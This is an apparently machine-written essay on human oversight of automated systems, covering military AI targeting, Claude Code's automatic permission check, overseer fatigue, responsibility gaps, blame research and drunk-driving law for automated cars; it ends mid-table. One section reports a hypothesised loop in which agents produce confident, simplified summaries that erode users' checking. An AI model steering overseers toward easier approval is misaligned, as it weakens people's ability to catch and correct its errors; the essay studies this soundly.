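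More time alone might not have saved the school. An officer who spent an hour rereading the database entry would have seen the same wrong label. An analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, so a five-minute online search might have found it. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.

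In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were calling for the results. By late October the Pentagon had still not published them, so the officials' account of Maven's role remains unconfirmed.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US military's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023. It requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve some weapons before development and again before use.

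The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. This flexibility is sensible because a ship's defence against incoming missiles may have to fire within seconds, while a planned strike on a building can wait for another look. But the wording gives an officer no minimum time per target and no guaranteed right to delay. The directive also applies to weapons, whereas Maven is software that recommends targets to people. A missile that goes exactly where a commander sends it can meet the directive's standard even if the commander spent ten seconds reviewing a list of outdated addresses.

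Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026. The group works by consensus, so any one government can block a text. Its drafts have referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is as open to interpretation as the American wording. By December 2026 no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force.

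A more useful rule could list what an overseer needs, such as access to the underlying intelligence, the date of the last check, and authority to remove a target without a superior's agreement. Investigators could verify each of these afterwards more easily than they could verify "appropriate" judgement.

### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents have brought the same problem into ordinary offices. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked for approval before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing this default on several plans with an automatic check that blocks risky actions and allows the rest.

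Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change by reporting that users approve 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the requests switched off. The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness, because if 99 commands in 100 are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which is more telling. They seem willing to say no when asked about what they want done, though a plan may also be easier to dislike than a single command.

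Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task. At some point, each of them saw one request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals make it possible to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
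|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both a person and the automatic check, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. Adding the person would have raised the automatic check's catch rate by about half a percentage point.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Unlike the radar operators, the testers always had something to respond to. They may have learned to treat each request as an interruption to get past.

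Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. The experiment also compared only catch rates, so it doesn't show whether the automatic check is better overall. That also depends on how often the check blocks safe commands, which is its equivalent of a wrongful override.

Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. However, people chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

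### How agents wear down the people who supervise them

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on human oversight concerns conventional AI. A risk score gives a reviewer one thing to check, whereas an agent produces a long stream of plans, reasoning, commands and results, faster than most people can read. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents not only tires people but also "degrades the overseer" by gradually destroying the abilities that supervision needs.

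They describe how this could happen:

1. A user faces more requests and more text than they can follow, so they start to rely on shortcuts. Some experienced developers, for example, assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passed its tests.
2. They do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose the skill, or never acquire it.
3. They approve more and question less.
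4. The developer of the agent treats those approvals as a sign of success and trains the next version on them.
5. The next version produces confident, simplified summaries that are easier to approve, and the user checks even less.

This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as a company measures approval when it wants careful approval. Anthropic's experiment supports the third step within a single session, and Bainbridge's argument about fading skills makes the second plausible over years. The last two steps are a prediction. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and don't measure it. A company could test for it by planting known errors in successive versions of an agent's work. If approval rates rose while users caught fewer of the planted errors, that would be good evidence for it.

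One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate the pages a search engine returns, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions while its plan is already under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. They might learn to ignore routine requests and concentrate on the few that matter, which would be an improvement if they could tell them apart.

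Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but say that a tired person won't read them and that explanations can be wrong. A third objection is that agents will become safe enough not to need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that training on people's preferences can't be trusted to make agents that safe if the people have stopped paying attention.

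Their remedies involve the employer as well as the software. An agent could finish a sensible unit of work before presenting it for review, instead of interrupting at every step. Employers could schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output. They could also ensure that whoever approves an agent's work does not benefit from getting it finished. Tracking how quickly reviewers approve work could reveal when they have stopped checking it, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is also workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data to judge performance.

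Anthropic's automatic check fits part of this advice, since it reserves people's attention for fewer decisions. It also moves some of the work to the colleagues who review code. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the check submit about 25% more batches of code changes. If the same colleagues review those batches in the same hours, each batch gets a fifth less time.

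## Who is responsible when the overseer had little control

When an automated decision harms somebody, people want someone to answer for it, and the overseer is often the easiest person to find because her name is on the approval or she was in the driver's seat. Matthias (2004) notes in *The responsibility gap* that calling someone responsible can mean that they should be able to explain what they intended and believed, or that they deserve a reaction such as resentment or praise. A reviewer with 14 seconds for each case can explain why she approved a wrong decision, but it is much less clear that she deserves blame for it.

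### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Blame has two classic conditions, which go back to Aristotle. The person must have had control over what happened, and must have known, or been able to know, what they were doing. For example, a driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who gives an injection from a mislabelled bottle lacks knowledge.

Matthias applies these conditions to machines. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user by explaining in the manual what the machine will do. If you burn your house down with a normal candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

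This no longer works when a machine learns while in use. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and chooses later routes by comparing new pictures with old ones. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't command it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound program, but the route depended on pictures the rover took after landing. Neither could control or predict the move, so neither meets the conditions for blame. Blaming the rover makes little sense either, which leaves a responsibility gap.

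Adding an overseer does not always close the responsibility gap. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. An expert who checked each diagnosis could take responsibility for it, but the program is needed only where no such expert is available.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody could predict this failure" to "nobody is to blame". The programmer can't know which hole the rover will fall into, but can know that it will sometimes misjudge the ground. Matthias accepts that a company might be at fault for selling a learning machine without proper warnings. The designers of the cancer program chose to accept more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, and a patient could reasonably ask them to defend that choice.

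Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses the gap to argue against autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The system hasn't malfunctioned. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

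The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets, and a system that learns can make choices they neither wanted nor expected. The commanding officer took a risk, like an officer who fires artillery knowing that some shells will land off target, except that shells don't choose where to land. Sparrow thinks that the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choices. Punishing the machine would mean nothing unless it could suffer. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders don't fully control but are too young to be held responsible for them.

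Sparrow believes we owe it even to our enemies that someone takes responsibility for killing them, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But approval takes time and needs a communications link that an enemy can attack, so armies would have strong reasons to drop the requirement. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on software that marks other aircraft as friend or foe. The people who approved the strike on the school in Minab similarly depended on outdated records.

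### Whether the gap is real, and whether it matters

Some critics reply that somebody can always be held to account. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke points to the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility among many people. One official may have chosen to approve the weapon after too little testing, and an officer may have chosen to send it into a crowded city. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility takes several forms, and that where one doesn't fit, another may. An officer who doesn't deserve punishment may still have to explain why she used the weapon, and the manufacturer may have to change it.

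These replies work well when people know roughly how often a system fails. If Lavender's error rate really was 10%, officers who knew this could have expected about one in ten names to be wrong, even though they couldn't have said which. The replies work less well if everyone took reasonable care. A careful officer can explain herself and apologise, but she hasn't committed a war crime. Whether a gap remains in that case depends on what we owe the victims. Tigard's answer is enough if we owe them an explanation and a remedy, but not if we owe them somebody who deserves punishment.

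John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. Suppose two patients need a hospital's last ventilator. A doctor who chooses between them will fail one, and may feel guilty for years even if the choice was reasonable. Letting a machine choose could spare the doctor that burden. However, this argument applies only to choices with no good option, and not to mistakes such as wrongly stopping a family's benefit. Somebody also has to write the rule for allocating ventilators, so the hospital may only have moved the painful choice to a committee.

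### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven want to design systems so that gaps don't arise. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: its actions trace back to at least one person, among those who designed or use it, who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

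Suppose driver assistance is keeping a car at the 30 mph limit outside a school while children run out between parked cars. The driver and the engineers care more about the children's safety than about arriving a minute sooner. If the system slows the car because children are near, it tracks that reason. If it responds only to the speed sign and continues at 30, it fails the tracking condition, even though the car is within the limit.

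A driver satisfies the tracing condition if she knows that the sensors can't detect a child behind a parked car and that slowing down is therefore her job, but not if she thinks the car can handle everything. An engineer hundreds of miles away could also satisfy the condition by understanding this weakness and accepting responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person to intervene directly. A car that slows for children could be under meaningful human control while its driver does nothing, but the Cigna doctors had very little control over the refusals they signed without opening the files.

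The definition doesn't settle whose reasons are relevant. Parents may want every car to pass the school at walking pace, while a driver who is late may not, and the manufacturer may worry that constant braking will put off buyers. Robbins's proposed rule that people make all the value judgements would keep accountability clear, but only if people have time to make them.

### Blame for an earlier choice

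Sometimes a person who lacked control over an action is still responsible for it because of an earlier choice, which is called prior fault. For example, a man drinks eight pints, drives home and hits a cyclist because he is too drunk to brake in time. He lacked control at that moment, but we still blame him because he was sober when he started drinking and could have stopped or left the car behind. Aristotle mentions a law that doubled the penalty for offences people committed while drunk, on the grounds that they could have avoided getting drunk.

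The earlier choice has to meet the knowledge condition as well as the control condition. If someone secretly added vodka to the man's lemonade, he did not choose to get drunk. If he did choose to, he is responsible for the harm only if he could have foreseen it at the time.

Manuel Vargas argues in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that this is a bigger problem than it looks. In one of his examples, a teenager, Jeff, deliberately makes himself more obnoxious because obnoxious boys seem to be popular. Years later, as a manager, he lays off some employees in a cruel way without thinking about it. Most of us would blame him, but at 15 he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that Jeff only had to foresee the general kind of result, that he would treat people badly. On this view, it was enough that the drinker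 could foresee hitting somebody, even if he couldn't foresee hitting this cyclist.

Now suppose the man drinks because he plans to let his Level 2 car drive. If he knows the car needs a supervisor, he can foresee that he will be too drunk to supervise it. If a salesman told him it drives itself, he is less at fault, though he could have checked.

The same reasoning applies to sober overseers, but it may show that someone else is responsible. A driver who picks up her phone chooses to do something she knows will slow her reactions, while one whose mind wanders after 40 quiet minutes makes no such choice. Switching on the assistance might count as one, but the manufacturer sold her the car intending her to use that feature. The reviewer with 14 seconds for each case could not judge them properly, and the manager who set her workload could have foreseen that.

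### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often stays with the person closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, though, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes didn't help, because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier and nothing in the control room showed it. The operators had to infer the reactor's water level from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much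 water and switched off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission also found problems throughout the system, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had time to recover, but the plane made the situation harder to understand. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped, only to start again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus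 knew about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones.

Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle in 2018. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept misclassifying her, because its programmers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It alerted the safety driver 0.2 seconds before the impact. The safety driver had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds, allegedly at her phone. The car's built-in emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but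 it was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber.

None of these operators was blameless. The safety driver's job was to watch the road, and if she chose to look at her phone instead, she was at fault before the crash. But she had no control over how the software classified pedestrians or whether the emergency braking was on. It seems fair to blame her for not watching, but unfair to treat that as the whole explanation for the death.

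Elish chose famous accidents, so her cases can't show how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, which was involved in six known massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong, and the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. Operators are probably more exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and public and they knew something was wrong.

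### What the person was able to change

Chiodo and colleagues think the law should pay more attention to what an arrangement lets the overseer change. They borrow a concept from the theory of computation, the oracle machine, which is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is the overseer. A question is "real" if different answers lead to different possible results, not counting an emergency stop.

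| Arrangement | Real questions | What the person can do | Mathematical equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Let the machine finish or stop it | Total function |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Determine the final result | Many-one reduction |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly with no limit | Change the course of the work repeatedly | Turing reduction |

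The mathematics leaves out human limits. A program could in principle replace 20 yes-or-no questions with one choice from a list of all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible sets of answers. Most people can answer 20 questions, but that list is too long for anyone to read.

Every real question a program asks its overseer reveals something about what the program is doing, which makes the result easier to explain but makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake. If a loan officer can only accept or reject the program's final recommendation, her contribution is obvious. If she answered 20 questions along the way, it can be hard to tell whether her fourth answer was decisive or made no difference. Chiodo and colleagues therefore describe an "unavoidable" trade-off between explaining a result and attributing responsibility for it.

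"Unavoidable" seems too strong. With a complete log, an investigator could change the fourth answer, rerun the program and see whether the result differed. This would be less reliable if the new answer led to new questions, because someone would have to guess how the officer would have answered them. Identifying who clicked "approve" doesn't make it fair to blame them. That person may have had the least control and knowledge of anyone involved, and so may be in the moral crumple zone.

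Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, when nobody can determine what caused a harm. Some workers had breathed in asbestos at several jobs, and nobody could tell which exposure had made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused, but Parliament soon let mesothelioma victims claim the full amount from any one of the employers.

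### Whom the public blames

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and Bonnefon, 2020) describes five studies of how people assign blame when a person and a machine share the driving. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other was supposed to correct its mistakes. If only one of them made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether it was the person or the machine.

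When the person and the machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the person more. On a 100-point scale, the difference in blame was about 17 points in each of the first two studies and 11 points in a study that presented the crash as a newspaper article. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans it was 2.6 points, so the bias may be small in the general public.

Participants also blamed the machine less when its backup was human. When the machine was the main driver and failed to swerve, they gave it an average of 57 points of blame with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup.

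Later experiments found that people blame humans who had no real control. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024) reports that people assign more responsibility to someone who could in theory have taken over, even if that person lacked the time or ability to do so. In seven experiments with 2,668 participants, Zhai, Wang and Liu's *Not in Control, but Liable?* (2024) found that people held passengers in driverless cars more responsible for a crash than passengers in ordinary taxis, though neither could control the car. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) notes that people blame such passengers partly because they expect them to foresee possible harm, so the reasoning behind prior fault extends even to someone who only got into a car.

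Other studies found that people blamed machines more than humans. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021) describes experiments in which participants blamed an automated system more than a human driver for a similar crash. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) also found more blame for automated vehicles, however difficult the situation was. But these studies compared a machine's crash with a person's crash, rather than comparing a machine and a person who were both driving the same car.

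*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) describes three studies, with 628 participants, about people and machines that acted independently but contributed to the same harm. Participants blamed whichever had violated a norm, whether it was the person or the machine. So people may be harsher on a human who was supposed to supervise the machine, or who seems to have had a chance to step in, rather than on humans in general.

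American law doesn't let a jury assign fault to an AI system. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where that blame goes instead. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI.

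The researchers then explained that an AI can't be legally at fault, and asked the participants to divide the blame again. Where someone had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers calculated the shift. Even by the lowest estimate, the blame doesn't always pass to the company, which is usually in the best position to fix the system.

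### Sharing the cost of the risk

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin accept that the person in an automated car can have a duty to intervene as long as they have a real chance of preventing a crash. But as cars get better, people can't stay alert for the few dangers that remain. A duty to intervene would then do little for safety, and people who can't drive would lose much of the benefit of automated cars.

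Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose holding users responsible for the risk they take by using a self-driving car, not for the crash itself. Suppose two people use the same model in the same way, but only one of the cars hits someone. Both owners took the same risk and differ only in luck. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore think all users should share the cost, through a tax or compulsory insurance. If a million cars caused 50 serious crashes a year at £2 million each (invented figures), each owner would pay £100 a year.

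This would compensate victims even when nobody deserves blame. But it assumes that users have all taken much the same risk, and someone who gets drunk and then relies on a Level 2 car to drive them home has taken a greater one.

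## Drunk driving with driver assistance switched on: who counts as the driver

In January 2018, the California Highway Patrol received calls about a car stopped on the San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge. Officers found a Tesla in the middle lane with a man unconscious behind the wheel, and had to open the door to wake him. KTVU's *CHP* reports that his blood alcohol was more than twice the legal limit. He told the officers that the car had been on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system.

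CBS News' *Man Arrested On Suspicion Of DUI* (2018) reproduces the Highway Patrol's post about a man's arrest for drunk driving. The post said that the car had gone to the tow yard and added "no it didn't drive itself".

He may have been telling the truth about Autopilot. If so, software had been steering and controlling the speed, which is most of what people usually mean by driving. Whether that could excuse him depends on how the law defines driving and what he still had to do with Autopilot on.

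### Driving, operating and being in control

California's leading decision on the meaning of "drive" is *Mercer v. Department of Motor Vehicles* (1991), from the state's Supreme Court. A police officer found Barrie Mercer slumped over the wheel of a legally parked car with the engine running. When the officer woke him, Mercer began pulling at the gear lever as if to set off. He refused an alcohol test, saying "I wasn't driving", and the state revoked his licence. The court sided with Mercer because the officer had never seen the car move and so could not lawfully arrest him for drunk driving.

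American drunk-driving laws use three main terms:

- To drive is to make a vehicle move deliberately, which the court called "volitional movement". A few inches can be enough.
- To operate a vehicle is broader. It usually includes working the controls that would set the car in motion, such as starting the engine, even if the car stays where it is.
- To be in actual physical control is to be able to make the vehicle move. The State of North Dakota defines it as being in immediate control or having the ability to operate the vehicle.

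In 1991, 43 states used one of the two broader terms, and most of their courts would have convicted a drunk person asleep at the wheel of a parked car with the engine running. California's first drunk-driving law, passed in 1913, also covered anyone who would "operate or drive", but legislators dropped "operate" in 1923. The court thought the narrower wording might be worth keeping because it encourages drunk drivers to stop and park until they are sober.

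Mercer's excuse would not have helped the man on the bridge, because a jury can infer that a car moved without hearing from anyone who saw it move. The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2502* (2026) describes an earlier case in which a court found enough evidence of driving when a car stood on a freeway, more than a mile from the nearest entrance, with its only occupant in the driver's seat. A jury could likewise infer that the Tesla had moved to reach the middle of the bridge.

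The remaining question is who moved the car. Under California's standard jury instruction, a person drives by intentionally causing a vehicle to move "by exercising actual physical control over it". According to the Senate committee's analysis, someone in the driver's seat who steers, accelerates or does anything else on purpose to move a partly automated car will probably count as driving. Courts have applied the word "driving" to a front-seat passenger who grabbed the wheel and to people in cars whose engines were not in use. Switching on Autopilot and letting it carry you across a bridge seems closer to ordinary driving than either of these examples.

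### California's AB 2502

In February 2026, California Assemblymember Gail Pellerin introduced a bill to remove any doubt about this. She cited the Bay Bridge arrest and other drivers who had passed out with Autopilot on, and blamed advertising that leads people to think their cars drive themselves. She said two in five new cars sold in the United States had partial automation.

Her bill, AB 2502, would have defined "drive" for the purposes of drunk driving, drunk driving that injures someone, killing someone while driving drunk, and the reduced charge of reckless driving that prosecutors sometimes accept in a plea bargain. The definition changed twice:

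1. The February text covered the volitional movement of a vehicle with Level 0, 1, 2 or 3 automation, as SAE defines those levels.
2. In July, senators replaced the levels with "driver support features" that require a person to supervise the vehicle so that it steers, brakes or accelerates as safety requires. The new text included features that need constant supervision and features that ask a person to take direct control.
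3. In August, they added that "drive" does not include operating a vehicle with features engaged that need no supervision and will never ask a person to take over.

The second change may have been a response to a warning in March from the Assembly Committee on Public Safety. The committee wrote in *AB 2502* (2026) that a list ending at Level 3 might imply that nobody can drive a Level 4 or Level 5 vehicle, even a drunk passenger who climbs into the front and starts steering. It also predicted that the bill's effect "may be limited", because any volitional movement of the vehicle already counted as driving.

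Police associations, motoring clubs and Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported the bill, and no organisation registered opposition. CalMatters' *AB 2502* (2026) records final votes of 40–0 in the Senate on 25 August and 79–0 in the Assembly the next day.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 27 September. In his message, he shared Pellerin's aim but gave two main reasons for the veto. First, the bill left terms such as "driver support features" undefined, so police officers, prosecutors and courts could have to settle "complex questions about a vehicle's software" before deciding whether a drunk person was driving, which might make convictions harder. Second, the Bay Bridge driver had been convicted under existing law. Newsom asked legislators to try again in 2027 with a broader framework covering different vehicle technologies and traffic offences.

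A two-thirds vote in each house can override a veto, and AB 2502 had passed by far more than that. But GovBuddy's *AB 2502* (2026) notes that overrides are rare, and in early October it still listed the bill as vetoed.

### Whether the veto identifies a real problem

The first reason has merit. SAE's chart uses "driver support features" only for Levels 0 to 2, and calls the features at Level 3 and above "automated driving features". AB 2502 used "driver support features" for features that ask a person to take over, which is how Level 3 works. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that a Level 3 system is not a driver support feature. The bill's reference to takeover requests should defeat that argument, but defining the term would have prevented it.

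The sentence added in August is a bigger problem. Suppose a drunk man steers his car home by hand with automatic emergency braking switched on. The braking system needs no supervision and never prompts him to take over. Under a literal reading of the bill's last sentence, he is not driving. A judge would probably reject that reading because legislators plainly did not intend it. But California courts interpret criminal laws strictly, and nobody could make this argument under the existing law.

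The definition also leaves a gap at Level 4. Some Level 4 cars might request that the person inside take over near the edge of the area the car can handle, but stop safely by themselves if the person does nothing. The occupant would not clearly be driving under the first part of the definition, because the car does not require supervision, but the exclusion would not clearly protect them either, because the car makes requests.

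The officer at the roadside also has a problem, because two cars with a sleeping person in the front seat can look the same from outside even if one has a Level 2 system and the other a Level 4. Going back to the SAE levels would not solve this completely. In JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, the lawyer William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman note that the level depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, which an officer can't see by looking at the car.

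Newsom's second reason is weaker. A conviction shows that a prosecutor can win a case like this one, but it does not bind other courts, and the Bay Bridge case involved the easiest kind of system to classify. A conviction also does nothing to correct the belief that Autopilot makes drinking acceptable, which was part of the bill's purpose.

The veto was a reasonable judgement about the bill's wording, but it leaves the law on Level 3 and privately owned Level 4 cars as unclear as before. A shorter bill could have avoided the exclusion by covering anyone who steers, brakes or accelerates, and anyone the car relies on to watch the road or take over.

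### Drunk at Level 2

A Level 2 system can fail without warning, and the driver is responsible for noticing when it does. A driver who says that the car was driving is admitting that he didn't do his part. He can't claim that the software made him unnecessary, because the manufacturer designed the system to need a driver when it fails. Under the principle of prior fault, being too drunk to supervise the car doesn't excuse him either, because he was sober when he chose to drink and rely on it.

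A driver can also supervise the car from outside it. Tesla's "Actually Smart Summon" brings a car a short distance across a car park to its owner. Off the Kuff's *Autonomous vehicles and drunk driving* quotes a magazine writer who wondered whether a drunk owner has technically driven if he summons the car so that a sober friend can drive it home. In California he may well have, since he deliberately made the car move and slight movement is enough. This is much less dangerous than a motorway trip, but a drunk person watching from a doorway is still a poor judge of whether the car is about to hit someone.

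### Drunk at Level 3

The case for excusing a drunk person is stronger at Level 3, where the system does all the driving within its limits and the person is allowed to watch a film. Someone who can look away from the road for half an hour may not see why it matters how much he has drunk.

Being drunk matters even when the system is driving, because the person may have to take over at short notice. A UN regulation for automated lane-keeping systems, which European countries use, gives the person ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. A sober person who is using a phone or watching a film can stop in that time, but a drunk person can't sober up. Alcohol leaves the blood at only about 0.015 percentage points an hour, so someone at 0.16%, twice the American limit, would need more than five hours to get down to 0.08%.

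The same regulation requires the car to stop itself if nobody responds. This lowers the risk, but a car that stops in its lane can cause a crash, and a drunk person who wakes to an alarm might make things worse, for example by swerving.

American law is less settled here than at Level 2. Widen and Koopman point out that a manufacturer can't decide who is criminally liable by writing in the manual that the person may look away. A court could hold the person responsible for a failure even while the system is driving as intended. It is also unclear whether their responsibility begins at the takeover request or only after the ten seconds have passed.

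These questions are difficult when the person is sober and may have done everything the manufacturer asked. But if the offence is being unfit for the role, rather than causing the crash, a drunk person commits it by setting off, so nobody has to decide whether he should have reacted in six seconds or ten.

### Drunk at Level 4

A Level 4 car needs no human to drive or supervise it while it operates within the conditions it was designed for. Someone who gets drunk and takes a driverless taxi home is following the advice of road safety campaigns.

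Laws written for human drivers could still apply to a drunk person riding in a fully autonomous car. Carson (2021), in *My Car Is My Designated Driver*, examined Alabama law, which forbids a drunk person to drive or to be in "actual physical control" of a vehicle. Courts there have applied the second phrase to someone at the wheel of a broken-down car under tow. Carson concludes that the occupant of a fully autonomous car is probably not its driver but may legally be in control of it, and argues for an exemption. The exemption is right because a passenger who types in an address has no more control over the car's safety than one who tells a taxi driver where to go.

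California's vehicle code defines the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, the person who switches the technology on, so a drunk man who switches on his Level 4 car and rides alone in the back is its operator. But the drunk-driving law applies to people who "drive", which the state's Supreme Court has distinguished from "operate". According to the Senate committee's analysis, it would be very hard to prove that someone in the back seat who never touches the controls moved the car volitionally.

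A privately owned Level 4 car with a steering wheel is the hardest case, because its owner can change roles during a trip. He may leave a bar drunk as a passenger, decide that the car is too slow, and take over. The law could treat him as a passenger until he touches the controls and as a driver afterwards. A safer solution is for the car to lock its controls for the whole trip when he asks to be a passenger.

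If a vehicle's safeguard is a remote person, that person needs to be sober. Alabama treats the remote driver of a commercial truck as its operator, and Carson notes that the state could charge that driver with drunk driving even if they were in another state at the time.

### The rules in Britain and Germany

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out the roles in statute instead of relying on old meanings of "drive". A feature counts as self-driving only if the government authorises it, which requires that the car can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A Level 2 system can't qualify, so the person using one remains an ordinary driver.

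Some authorised features will need a "user-in-charge", someone who sits where they could control the car but isn't controlling it. They are generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, for example if it runs a red light. The immunity ends if the car asks them to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. They keep a driver's other duties, including being fit to drive, so they can't be drunk. Other features will need no user-in-charge, so everyone in the car will be a passenger, and a licensed company will be responsible for overseeing the trip.

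This answers part of Newsom's objection. A British officer would have to establish only whether the government had authorised the feature, whether it needs a user-in-charge and whether it was on, not what the software can do. The Act became law in May 2024, but its main provisions need further regulations to take effect, and in 2025 the government was aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027.

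Germany's rules for Level 3 systems have been in force since 2017. Under its Road Traffic Act, a person who activates an automated driving function and uses it to control the vehicle is still the driver, even when not steering. They may turn their attention away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay, either when the system alerts them or when it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the situation. The criminal offence of drunk driving, which is defined using the same German verb for "drive", applies to anyone who drives a vehicle while too drunk to do so safely. A drunk person using a Level 3 system would therefore be very unlikely to succeed in arguing that the car was the driver.

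A 2021 amendment allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if a person, called the "technical supervisor", can remotely switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre.

| | What the car needs from the person | AB 2502 as passed | Britain's 2024 Act | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Constant supervision | Driving | Ordinary driver | Driver |
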